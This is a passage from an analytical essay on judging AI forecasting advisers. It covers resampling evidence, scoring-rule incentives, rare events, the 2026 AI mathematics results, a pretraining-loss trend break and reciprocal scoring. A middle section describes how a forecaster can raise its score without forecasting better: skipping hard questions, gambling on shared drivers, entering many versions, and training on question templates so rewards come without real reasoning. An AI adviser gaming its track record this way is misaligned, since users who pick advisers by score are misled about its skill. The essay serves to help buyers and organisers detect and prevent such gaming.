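Bosse and colleagues have the strongest data for the view that AI can write enough questions. They drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from their 1,499 questions and ranked five models on each sample. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples. Larger models also beat smaller ones from the same family, as expected, which is further evidence that the ranking isn't just luck. The questions were varied as well. Another model compared random pairs of questions on the same topic, rated 70% of the pairs completely different and found no duplicates.

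But every sample came from the same autumn, so resampling can't show what would have happened in a different one. The outcomes of questions about different events can also share a cause. Only 29% of the questions resolved "yes", while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, so a model that leaned slightly more towards "no" gained on hundreds of questions together. That may be a real skill, because large institutions tend to miss their deadlines, as Bosse and colleagues observe, but it may also have helped more than usual that autumn. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini is especially fragile, because an average correlation of about 0.0003 between the score differences would make it statistically insignificant.

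Tournaments with human forecasters are better evidence that a few hundred questions can be enough. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters this way, and they stayed accurate, which is a serious objection to reading too much into Aldous's simulation.

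The method works better for people than for AI advisers, though. Thousands of volunteers differ widely in skill, and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes only 31 to 125 independent questions. The project also needed a good group rather than the single best person, so a few lucky members did little harm. A buyer choosing between leading AI systems has to detect much smaller gaps.

Bastani and colleagues found that estimating a model's performance reliably takes about 50 days of forecasts, so ForecastBench waits that long before adding new models to its leaderboard. According to Dominus, about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there after that point, which is good enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for picking the best model.

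A buyer who has to choose one of two advisers could reasonably ignore the 5% test and take the one with the better score. With a true gap of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 200 independent questions, this rule picks the better adviser 92% of the time. That falls to 77% if the questions come from 20 model releases with a correlation of 0.3 within each release. It falls to 67% if every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.05, and asking thousands more questions about the same year would barely raise it. At 67%, the score is still worth using when the advisers cost the same, but a moderate difference in price could justify choosing the adviser with the worse score.

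## How can a forecaster raise its score without forecasting better?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that advisers answer the same questions and report what they believe. An adviser can raise its score without forecasting better by skipping hard questions, gambling, entering many times, or training on the kind of question that counts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters who do what a flawed score rewards will rise to the top even if they don't mean to exploit it.

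### Choosing the questions

Suppose adviser A answers 50 easy questions with an average Brier score of 0.02 and 50 hard ones with an average of 0.22, for an overall score of 0.12. Adviser B answers only the easy questions and averages 0.03. B looks four times as good as A, although it did worse on the questions they both answered.

Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect its score. A forecaster that correctly gives an event probability *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Answering can be expected to worsen its average whenever this is higher than its current average. With an average of 0.12, A should skip every question with a true probability between about 14% and 86%, even if it knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 35% and 65% would worsen A's average whatever happened, because even the more favorable outcome would score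 at least 0.35², or 0.1225. Decision-makers often most want advice on these uncertain questions.

Scoring forecasters by their average lead over the crowd changes which questions they gain by skipping. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and an adviser correctly forecasts 0%, the adviser beats the crowd by only 0.0025. An adviser that usually leads by 0.05 would lower its average by answering this question.

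ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment has a similar weakness. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market on questions where the market is uncertain, so an entrant free to choose its questions would pick those.

A user could also compare A and B only on the questions they both answered, which puts A ahead. But B chose those questions, and it may have chosen the subject it knows best. It is safer for someone else to finalize the list of questions before any adviser sees it. Whoever writes the list, though, decides which skills count. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues break down, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict. A list about AI could lean just as heavily towards benchmarks.

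### Leaving questions unanswered

Even with a fixed list, the organisers have to decide how to score a missing answer. ForecastBench requires answers to 95% of the questions and counts each missing one as a forecast of 50%. If it dropped the 95% requirement and B entered, B's 50 missing answers would score 0.25 each and its average would be 0.14, worse than A's 0.12. A calibrated forecaster can't expect to gain by skipping a question when missing answers count as 50%, because its expected score for a forecast of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.25.

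Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in skipped questions with the crowd's median forecast instead. If the crowd scored 0.20 on the hard questions, B would average 0.115 and beat A. This is partly fair, because a user who followed B, and the crowd whenever B gave no forecast, would have done better than one who followed A. But an adviser that never answered would get the crowd's record, so users also need to know how many of the forecasts were its own. The method doesn't work for many detailed questions about AI policy, because there is no crowd forecast for them.

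Some contests compare each forecaster's score on a question with the others' average score and add up the differences, counting a skipped question as zero. Even someone who knows nothing about a question can then expect to do better by repeating the crowd's average forecast than by skipping it. Suppose two people forecast 30% and 70%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. A newcomer who copies their average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 and gains 0.04. One top-50 forecaster on Metaculus thought that copying the median there could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months.

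An adviser that must answer every question also can't show that it knows when to say "I don't know". An alternative is to reward guessing more. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister and to state its confidence, *c*, in each answer. Under their version of the Brier score, an answer whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right earns *c*² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance earns only 0.01. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added a point for each correct answer, that fell to about 4% and accuracy improved. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly.

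The timing of answers can matter as well. When Sempere and Lawsen were writing, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's scores over the days a question had actually been open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will announce a new model in the next two weeks, and otherwise it won't do so this year. If the announcement comes, those two weeks are the forecaster's whole record on the question. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says *q* for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

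0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*².

This is lowest, and so best, when *q* is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. Many AI questions have this structure, because a "will it happen by December?" question can resolve early only as "yes". Giving each day the same weight, whether or not the question closes early, fixes the problem, but questions that close early then count for very little.

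The IARPA tournament had the same flaw. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed this out at the time, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Sempere and Lawsen think the Good Judgment Project would still have won under a proper rule.

### Betting on a shared driver

Suppose 100 questions all have the same answer, decided by one coin flip. In AI, the flip might represent whether a new training method works. An honest adviser says 50% every time and is certain to score 0.25. The table compares this adviser with two gamblers. The last column assumes four periods, each with its own coin flip.

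| Forecast on all 100 questions | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" | Expected score | Chance of beating the honest adviser in one period | Chance over four periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 6% |

Suppose a coin flip decides a question, and the adviser with the best Brier score wins. An adviser that forecasts a 100% chance of heads has an expected score twice as bad as that of an honest rival that forecasts 50%, but it wins half the time, however many honest rivals it has. An adviser that forecasts 60% wins just as often, and its expected score is only 0.01 worse than an honest rival's. Asking more questions doesn't help if the same flip decides them all.

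An honest forecaster does even worse when others gamble in opposite directions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides whether every event has a chance of two-thirds or one-third. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and the honest one says 50%. The gambler who guessed the coin correctly averages a log score of −0.64, the honest forecaster −0.69 and the other gambler −0.87. Given enough questions, the honest forecaster almost always comes second, although its expected score before the coin flip is the best of the three.

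People do gamble like this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right. The winner also considered how many rivals were likely to make similar forecasts.

When there are few questions, gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of finishing near the top, even if the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numerical questions, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it was honest and 17.3% when it distorted two of its answers. The second figure is probably a little high, because it is the best result from the many distortions they tried. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five less often than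 any other group, including the unskilled. Forecasters in the most successful group moved their forecast on the question closest to even odds to 0% or 100% at random. This advantage shrinks as the number of unrelated questions grows.

It isn't clear that AI systems gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues note that the systems' forecasts may not be consistent enough to make the same bet across a whole set of questions. But a user who picks the top-scoring system can still choose one whose bet happened to be right, even if nobody meant it to gamble.

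One countermeasure is to score advisers over several separate periods. The forecasts must also be made on different dates, so that a big event such as an election is uncertain in only one period. As the table shows, this works well against reckless gambling but slowly against mild gambling. Four one-year periods also take longer than most AI models stay in use.

Another remedy is to stop giving the prize automatically to the top scorer. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) proves that no contest without an element of chance can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest, and proposes lotteries in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. Suppose two advisers forecast a fair coin flip, and each one's chance of winning the prize is 50% plus half its lead in Brier points. If one honestly says 50% and the other says 100%, the second has a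 62.5% chance of winning if it is right about the flip and 12.5% if it is wrong. That averages 37.5%, less than the 50% it would have had by also saying 50%.

The drawback is that the better adviser is barely more likely to win the lottery. One that is truly better by 0.01 would win 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues can improve those odds by running a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. But this guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent, a condition that fails when the events share a driver.

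Organisers could also pay each adviser according to its own score, regardless of rank, but then they couldn't fix the total prize money in advance. Neither method removes the commercial value of coming first. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but then people couldn't use the record to choose an adviser.

### Entering many versions

A developer can remove the risk from gambling by entering two versions of its forecaster. If one version assigns 100% to every question in the coin-flip example and the other assigns 0%, one of them is certain to get a perfect score. With ten separate coin flips, 1,024 versions, one for each possible sequence of results, would guarantee one perfect record.

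Entering several versions of a model helps even if they all forecast honestly, because the luckiest of several equally good entries looks better than it is. The benefit is limited because versions of the same model share much of their luck. Developers can get a similar benefit by entering several contests and advertising only the best result.

A developer can also use extra entries to worsen the average score of its adviser's rivals. Suppose an adviser and its four rivals all score 0.20, so its lead over their average is zero. If its developer secretly adds an account that scores 0.70, the average of the others rises to 0.30 and the adviser leads by 0.10. Comparing advisers with a market price or a median largely prevents this.

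The obvious rule against multiple entries is to make each developer register every version before the questions open and name the one that counts. This rule makes public experiments harder. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so companies can test unfinished systems without embarrassment, but outsiders can't always tell how many entries belong to the same company.

### Training on the scored questions

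Training a model on past questions may make it a better forecaster. It may also teach the model how questions of a certain type usually turn out, which raises its score only while the test uses that type.

A question's wording can reveal a lot about its answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on four-option questions that a newer model had written from news articles. The small model was too old to know the outcomes and saw no news, but it chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording of questions from forecasting sites revealed less, and the model's accuracy was 55% on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

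Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a certain date. On Metaculus questions of the same form, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, almost half the trained model's score.

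Another reason for caution about this result is that the training questions ran until December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. The model may therefore have learned about events that happened after the test questions opened. As Paleka and colleagues warn, a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training on Polymarket events up to February 2026 and testing on events from March to May. On their main test, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (They sum the squared errors for every option, so scores can go up to 2.) To find out where the improvement came from, they gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model did better by about 0.06. With no articles, it still did better by 0.035, so more than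 half of that advantage didn't depend on reading evidence.

Without articles, the original model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have got by giving every option the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765. It seems to have learned mainly not to be overconfident when it knows little, which is useful in an adviser but isn't knowledge of the subject.

The evidence on whether such gains carry over to new kinds of question is mixed. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on real outcomes improved a model's Brier score by 27%. The trained model beat one seven times its size on questions built for the study and on Metaculus questions. In *FutureWorld* (2026), models trained only on yes-or-no questions also got better at multiple-choice and numerical ones, and improved in most subjects, but that test covered only five days of questions.

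Chandak and colleagues found much less carry-over. They trained one copy of a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 questions that asked for a name or a place. On a test of name-and-place questions, where higher scores are better, the original model scored −0.009, the copy trained on yes-or-no questions scored 0.004, and the copy trained on names and places scored 0.086. Training on names and places didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts either, while training on a mixture improved both. The question format may not explain the whole gap, because the yes-or-no questions went back five years, so the model probably knew many of the answers already and had less to learn from them.

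Training can also improve a model's score on one test and worsen it on another. When Ye and colleagues applied the method of Chandak and colleagues to their own model, its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main test. The confidence intervals overlap, so the worse result may be due to chance. But the method supplies articles during training, so the model may have learned to answer without doing enough research. After training, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4.

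Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model can earn rewards without reasoning properly more easily on forecasting questions than on other tasks. They suggest also rewarding the model for its answers to sub-questions. In an experiment by Chandak and colleagues, training on uncleaned questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because many of the questions contained their own answers. Their final model scored better overall but became less consistent, in that its probabilities for an event happening and not happening were further from adding up to 100%.

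The best protection is to change the form of the questions regularly and keep it secret until the developer has submitted its system. But outsiders can't check secret questions for ambiguity in advance, and changing the form makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. The secrecy also doesn't last, because the questions usually have to be sent to the developer's own servers. This matters less than it would in an ordinary exam, since nobody knows the answers yet, but the developer can train on similar questions before the next round.

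A buyer can run a small test of whether an adviser has learned little beyond the old templates by writing new questions in an unfamiliar form and giving them to two advisers. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that accuracy depends heavily on what people ask and how they ask it, and that adding news articles helped in some subjects and hurt in others. If one adviser relies on the old templates and is really 0.1 Brier points worse on the new questions, about 18 independent questions would usually be enough to show the gap, assuming a standard deviation of 0.15. Even a few dozen questions can't separate two good advisers.

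## Does a good score show judgment about rare events and turning points?

An adviser can answer every question honestly, earn an excellent average score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of a disaster, because errors in small probabilities have very little effect on the average. The score is also little evidence that the adviser can predict turning points if the record comes from a period when recent trends continued.

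### Small probabilities

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and an adviser forecasts 0.1%. This error worsens the adviser's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Forecasting 45% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.0025, about thirty times as much.

The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance often matters more to a decision than the difference between 45% and 50%, which changes few decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent an accident that costs $500 million. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and the safeguard is worth buying. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $0.5 million and the safeguard isn't worth its price.

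The log score does better. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the forecast, the expected cost is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

That comes to about 0.014 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for saying 0.1% instead of 1%, and 0.005 for saying 45% instead of 50%. But these are averages over many questions, and nearly all of the penalty for saying 0.1% comes from the few events that happen. With 20 questions about events that each have a 1% chance, there is an 82% chance that none happens. The adviser that said 0.1% will then score better under either rule than one that correctly said 1%.

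Exposing the error would take roughly 3,800 independent questions with the Brier score and 2,100 with the log score, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two advisers, though that formula works poorly for events this rare. Counting the events takes far fewer questions. Two or more events out of 300 would happen 80% of the time if 1% is right, but only about 4% of the time if 0.1% is right. The Brier comparison needs more questions because the 1% forecaster gets the better Brier score only if events happen more than 0.55% of the time, and 1% is harder to tell from 0.55% than from 0.1%.

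AI systems can easily write 300 questions, but 300 independent questions about unlikely AI events are hard to find. Errors in recording outcomes are also a serious problem. If 1% of 300 non-events are wrongly recorded as "yes", an adviser that correctly gave each a 0.1% chance will appear to have missed about three events.

Most real records mix rare events with near-even questions, which hides skill at predicting the rare events even more. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, and averages about 0.1, which is clearly better because lower scores are better.

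A forecaster that knew in advance which rare events would happen would gain only as much here as one with a modest ability to divide the even-odds events into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance. Under the log score, the second forecaster would have to divide them into roughly 80% and 20% to gain as much, so the rare events count for somewhat more.

A 2010 study of American football, quoted in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives a real example. The crudest model in the study considered only which team was playing at home. It was poor at spotting likely wins and losses, but this added little to its overall error because the league's salary caps keep most teams evenly matched. When the researchers looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the model's typical error rose from 14.5 to 15.1 points, while the errors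 of better methods barely changed. Even in these games, betting markets were only slightly more accurate than a simple model based on wins and losses. That is some evidence against large hidden differences in skill, but a lopsided football game is very different from a 1% event.

### When the size of the event matters

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020) that skill at yes-or-no forecasts may have little to do with real-world results, where people gain or lose according to how big an event is. Under some conditions, he adds, a good yes-or-no record may even go with worse results. For example, someone who sells disaster insurance too cheaply can correctly predict no disaster in 99 years out of 100 and go bankrupt in the other one.

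Two advisers can get the same score on a question about a rare event even if one expects four times as much damage as the other. Suppose both give a 5% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year. Suppose also that losses above $1 billion follow a power law, so the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is greater than 1, the average loss above that threshold is *α*/(*α* − 1) billion dollars, which is $1.5 billion if one adviser thinks *α* is 3 and $6 billion if the other thinks it is 1.2. If *α* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, although in practice something would limit the damage.

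Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered a later version of this argument in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say forecasting tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that resolve quickly, and were never meant to measure the size of catastrophes. They see the two approaches as complementary, since tournaments reward forecasters for catching real events without too many false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin. They also ask how he can justify extreme precautions without at least implicitly estimating a probability. But they admit it is unclear how much their methods improve judgments about rare, high-impact events.

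The reply works well when what matters is whether something happens, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill. It also seems right that precautions need probabilities, because no government can guard against every imaginable disaster. But Taleb is right about harms where a few events account for most of the total, such as large cyberattacks or pandemics. A good record on votes and benchmarks gives little reason to trust an adviser's view of how bad those events could get.

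### AI mathematics

The size of an event can matter for good news too. In September 2026, AI produced what seems to be a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an overview of mathematical discovery with AI, lists the systems involved as an internal Claude model and OpenAI's Astra, and the result as unconfirmed. By October, Todd reports, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. A question about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026 would have had the same answer without those other solutions.

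Very few forecasters expected this. The forecasts below are for slightly different events. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has the strictest rule, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, in a survey from December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | median date about 2054 | Todd |
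| Experts on the LEAP panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 | Murphy and colleagues |
| Benjamin Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 | Todd |
| 17 people on Metaculus, mid-2026 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 | Metaculus |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% | Alexander |

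These forecasts are closer to each other than their dates suggest. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. The Metaculus figure of 26.5% before 2030 implies about 4% for the second half of 2026, close to the 5% that Alexander reports.

One surprise is useful evidence about a 5% forecast, but it can't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. Suppose adviser A said 5% and adviser B said 25%. If the solution is confirmed, the outcome was five times as likely on B's figure as on A's, so someone who had found the two figures equally credible should favour B's by five to one.

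But their average scores would hardly differ. A's Brier score on the question would be 0.9025 and B's would be 0.5625, which would give B an advantage of only 0.0017 over a record of 200 questions. Detecting even a gap of 0.01 takes about 784 questions. An average that includes many questions about quarterly revenue could easily hide how well a forecaster did on the most important AI question of the year. That question may also be missing from the record, because under a rule like the one on Metaculus it stays open until a journal publishes the proof, and Todd says that formal validation could take several years.

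The forecasters who said 5% had some warning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and a Google DeepMind model both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. A month later, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) still called resolving major conjectures a distant prospect. In January 2026 AI solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these were minor, and one had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad.

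By May, AI's results were harder to dismiss as easy. An AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) judged the proof good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The paper also offered a bet that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than expected. By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) had found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI, and it listed only 196 as still open or partly open.

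The bet in May was simply that a trend would continue. The forecasters who said 5% were in effect expecting it to slow down before AI reached the hardest problems. Todd says one reason to expect this was that there might be a large gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives figures that suggest a smaller gap. By autumn, AI had solved ten of the 49 open problems in the FrontierMath collection, half of them with human help. They were six of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, two of the 18 in the next category, and two of the nine most important. These numbers are tiny, but they don't show success falling steadily as problems get more important.

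So forecasters could reach opposite answers depending on which trend they extended. AI's ability at mathematics had been rising quickly, which suggested a breakthrough, but AI had never solved a Millennium problem, which suggested another year without a solution. AI can improve steadily at mathematics without solving a famous problem until it reaches the level that problem requires.

### A break in pretraining loss

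Sometimes the underlying trend changes. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large collection of writing. Developers measure its success by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. It is the log score with the sign reversed, applied to text.

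In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on some of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a common measure of progress for AI developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%.

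Most of that improvement came late. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An adviser that forecast slow improvement every quarter would have had an excellent record over those years.

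Extending trends is usually sensible, and simple trend forecasts often beat individual people's. But a short record favours an adviser that almost rules out a break in the trend. Suppose every year has a 10% chance of a break that turns a whole set of questions to "yes", and otherwise they all resolve "no". One adviser correctly says 10% on each question and another says 1%. The second adviser's Brier score is better by 0.0099 in a year without a break and worse by 0.1701 in a year with one. There is a 59% chance that five years pass without a break, which leaves the worse adviser ahead however many questions the two have answered.

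Observers can also take a while to agree on what caused an apparent break in a trend. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test data was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast improvement may be mostly catching up.

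Forecasts for 2027 depend on whether the improvement was a one-off. If it was, the loss should soon return to falling slowly. If something lasting has changed, such as AI speeding up AI research, the loss could keep falling by about 0.156 a year. Asking whether OpenAI's loss will fall by more than 0.09 during 2027 would be a good test of advisers that disagree about this, provided OpenAI keeps publishing its loss on the same test data.

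An adviser's score will also depend on which measure the question uses. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss covers only pretraining, not the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of AI capability showed no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output.

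Breaks can also come at different times for different companies. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress on one of those indexes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An adviser could therefore predict one company's turning point correctly and miss the other's by a year.

Statistical tests can help detect a break in a trend once there is enough data from after it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

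New results can arrive too late even for forecasters who would have used them well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's time horizon for 80% success stood at 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between three and four hours for the end of the year. METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, but by Todd's count, AI had reached three hours in April. Many forecasters were probably predicting a change that had already happened but that METR hadn't yet measured.

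### Better questions and scores

Asking for quantiles instead of a single probability is a partial remedy. For example, an adviser might give the 95% quantile for a benchmark score, which is the value it thinks the score has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The usual penalty is 0.95 times the gap between the outcome and that value if the outcome is higher, and 0.05 times the gap if it is lower. The adviser minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the quantile it believes.

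Suppose two advisers had both given 50% as their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2026, but the first put its 95% quantile at 65% and the second, more cautious, put it at 90%. If the best score had been 50%, the second adviser would have done slightly worse on this quantile, with a penalty of 2.0 against 0.75. But AI reached 94% by September, so the second adviser's penalty is 3.8 and the first's is 27.6. A yes-or-no question about passing 60% would have resolved the same way at 61% as at 94%.

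Quantiles address only part of Taleb's objection. They show how far off a forecast was, but two advisers can agree on the 95% quantile and disagree completely about what lies beyond it.

A user can also give extreme outcomes more weight. If an adviser gives a full probability distribution for a number, the user can calculate its Brier score at every threshold and add up the results. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that users can count high thresholds more heavily without giving the adviser a reason to misreport its beliefs, as long as they set the weights in advance. But weighting doesn't add evidence. Counting every 1% question thirty times makes both errors and luck on those questions matter more, so a user would still need about 300 questions to expose the adviser that says 0.1%.

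If advisers are scored only on the shocks that happened, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch and colleagues, 2017) explains. Praise for a forecast that came true calls for the same caution. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but how much depends partly on which of his other bold predictions failed.

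The Forecasting Research Institute has found that people's answers about tiny probabilities depend heavily on how they are asked, a problem that arises before any scoring. After its 2022 tournament on existential risks, it asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median many thousands of times lower than people who answered in percentages. A user can test an AI adviser the same way in a few minutes. If its answers differ by a factor of a hundred, there is no point in waiting for 300 questions to resolve.

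## Can slow questions be scored before they resolve?

Organisers can score a slow question early by comparing a forecast with other forecasts on the same question instead of with the outcome. In an experiment with people, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It is much riskier with AI advisers, because language models often make the same mistakes as each other, and an adviser that shares the other forecasters' mistake scores well.

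### Reciprocal scoring

The best-tested method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues introduced in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The next day, the organiser can award each forecaster a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

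Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win only if they all give the same number. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three expect it, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and all three believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, then Bob and Charlie do best by modelling too.

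A forecaster therefore does best by reporting honestly if they expect the others to be careful and honest and have no reason to think the others will err in a particular direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the Schelling point, the answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Fifty copies of one model that search the same way would all find it or all miss it, so the chance that they all miss it would stay at 90%.

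### Two tests with people

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. They offered one group prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes and another group prizes for forecasts close to those of 17 superforecasters. They offered a control group only a lottery.

The median error scores (lower is better) were −0.53 for people judged by outcomes, −0.52 for those judged by the superforecasters' forecasts, and −0.34 for the control group. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Both groups clearly beat the control group.

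The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group judged by outcomes (p = 0.03) on another measure, which added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of five percentiles forecast for each quantity. A forecaster could improve their score on this measure by putting all five percentiles at their best guess. The reciprocal group's typical ranges were wider on eight of the ten questions, which may explain some of the difference.

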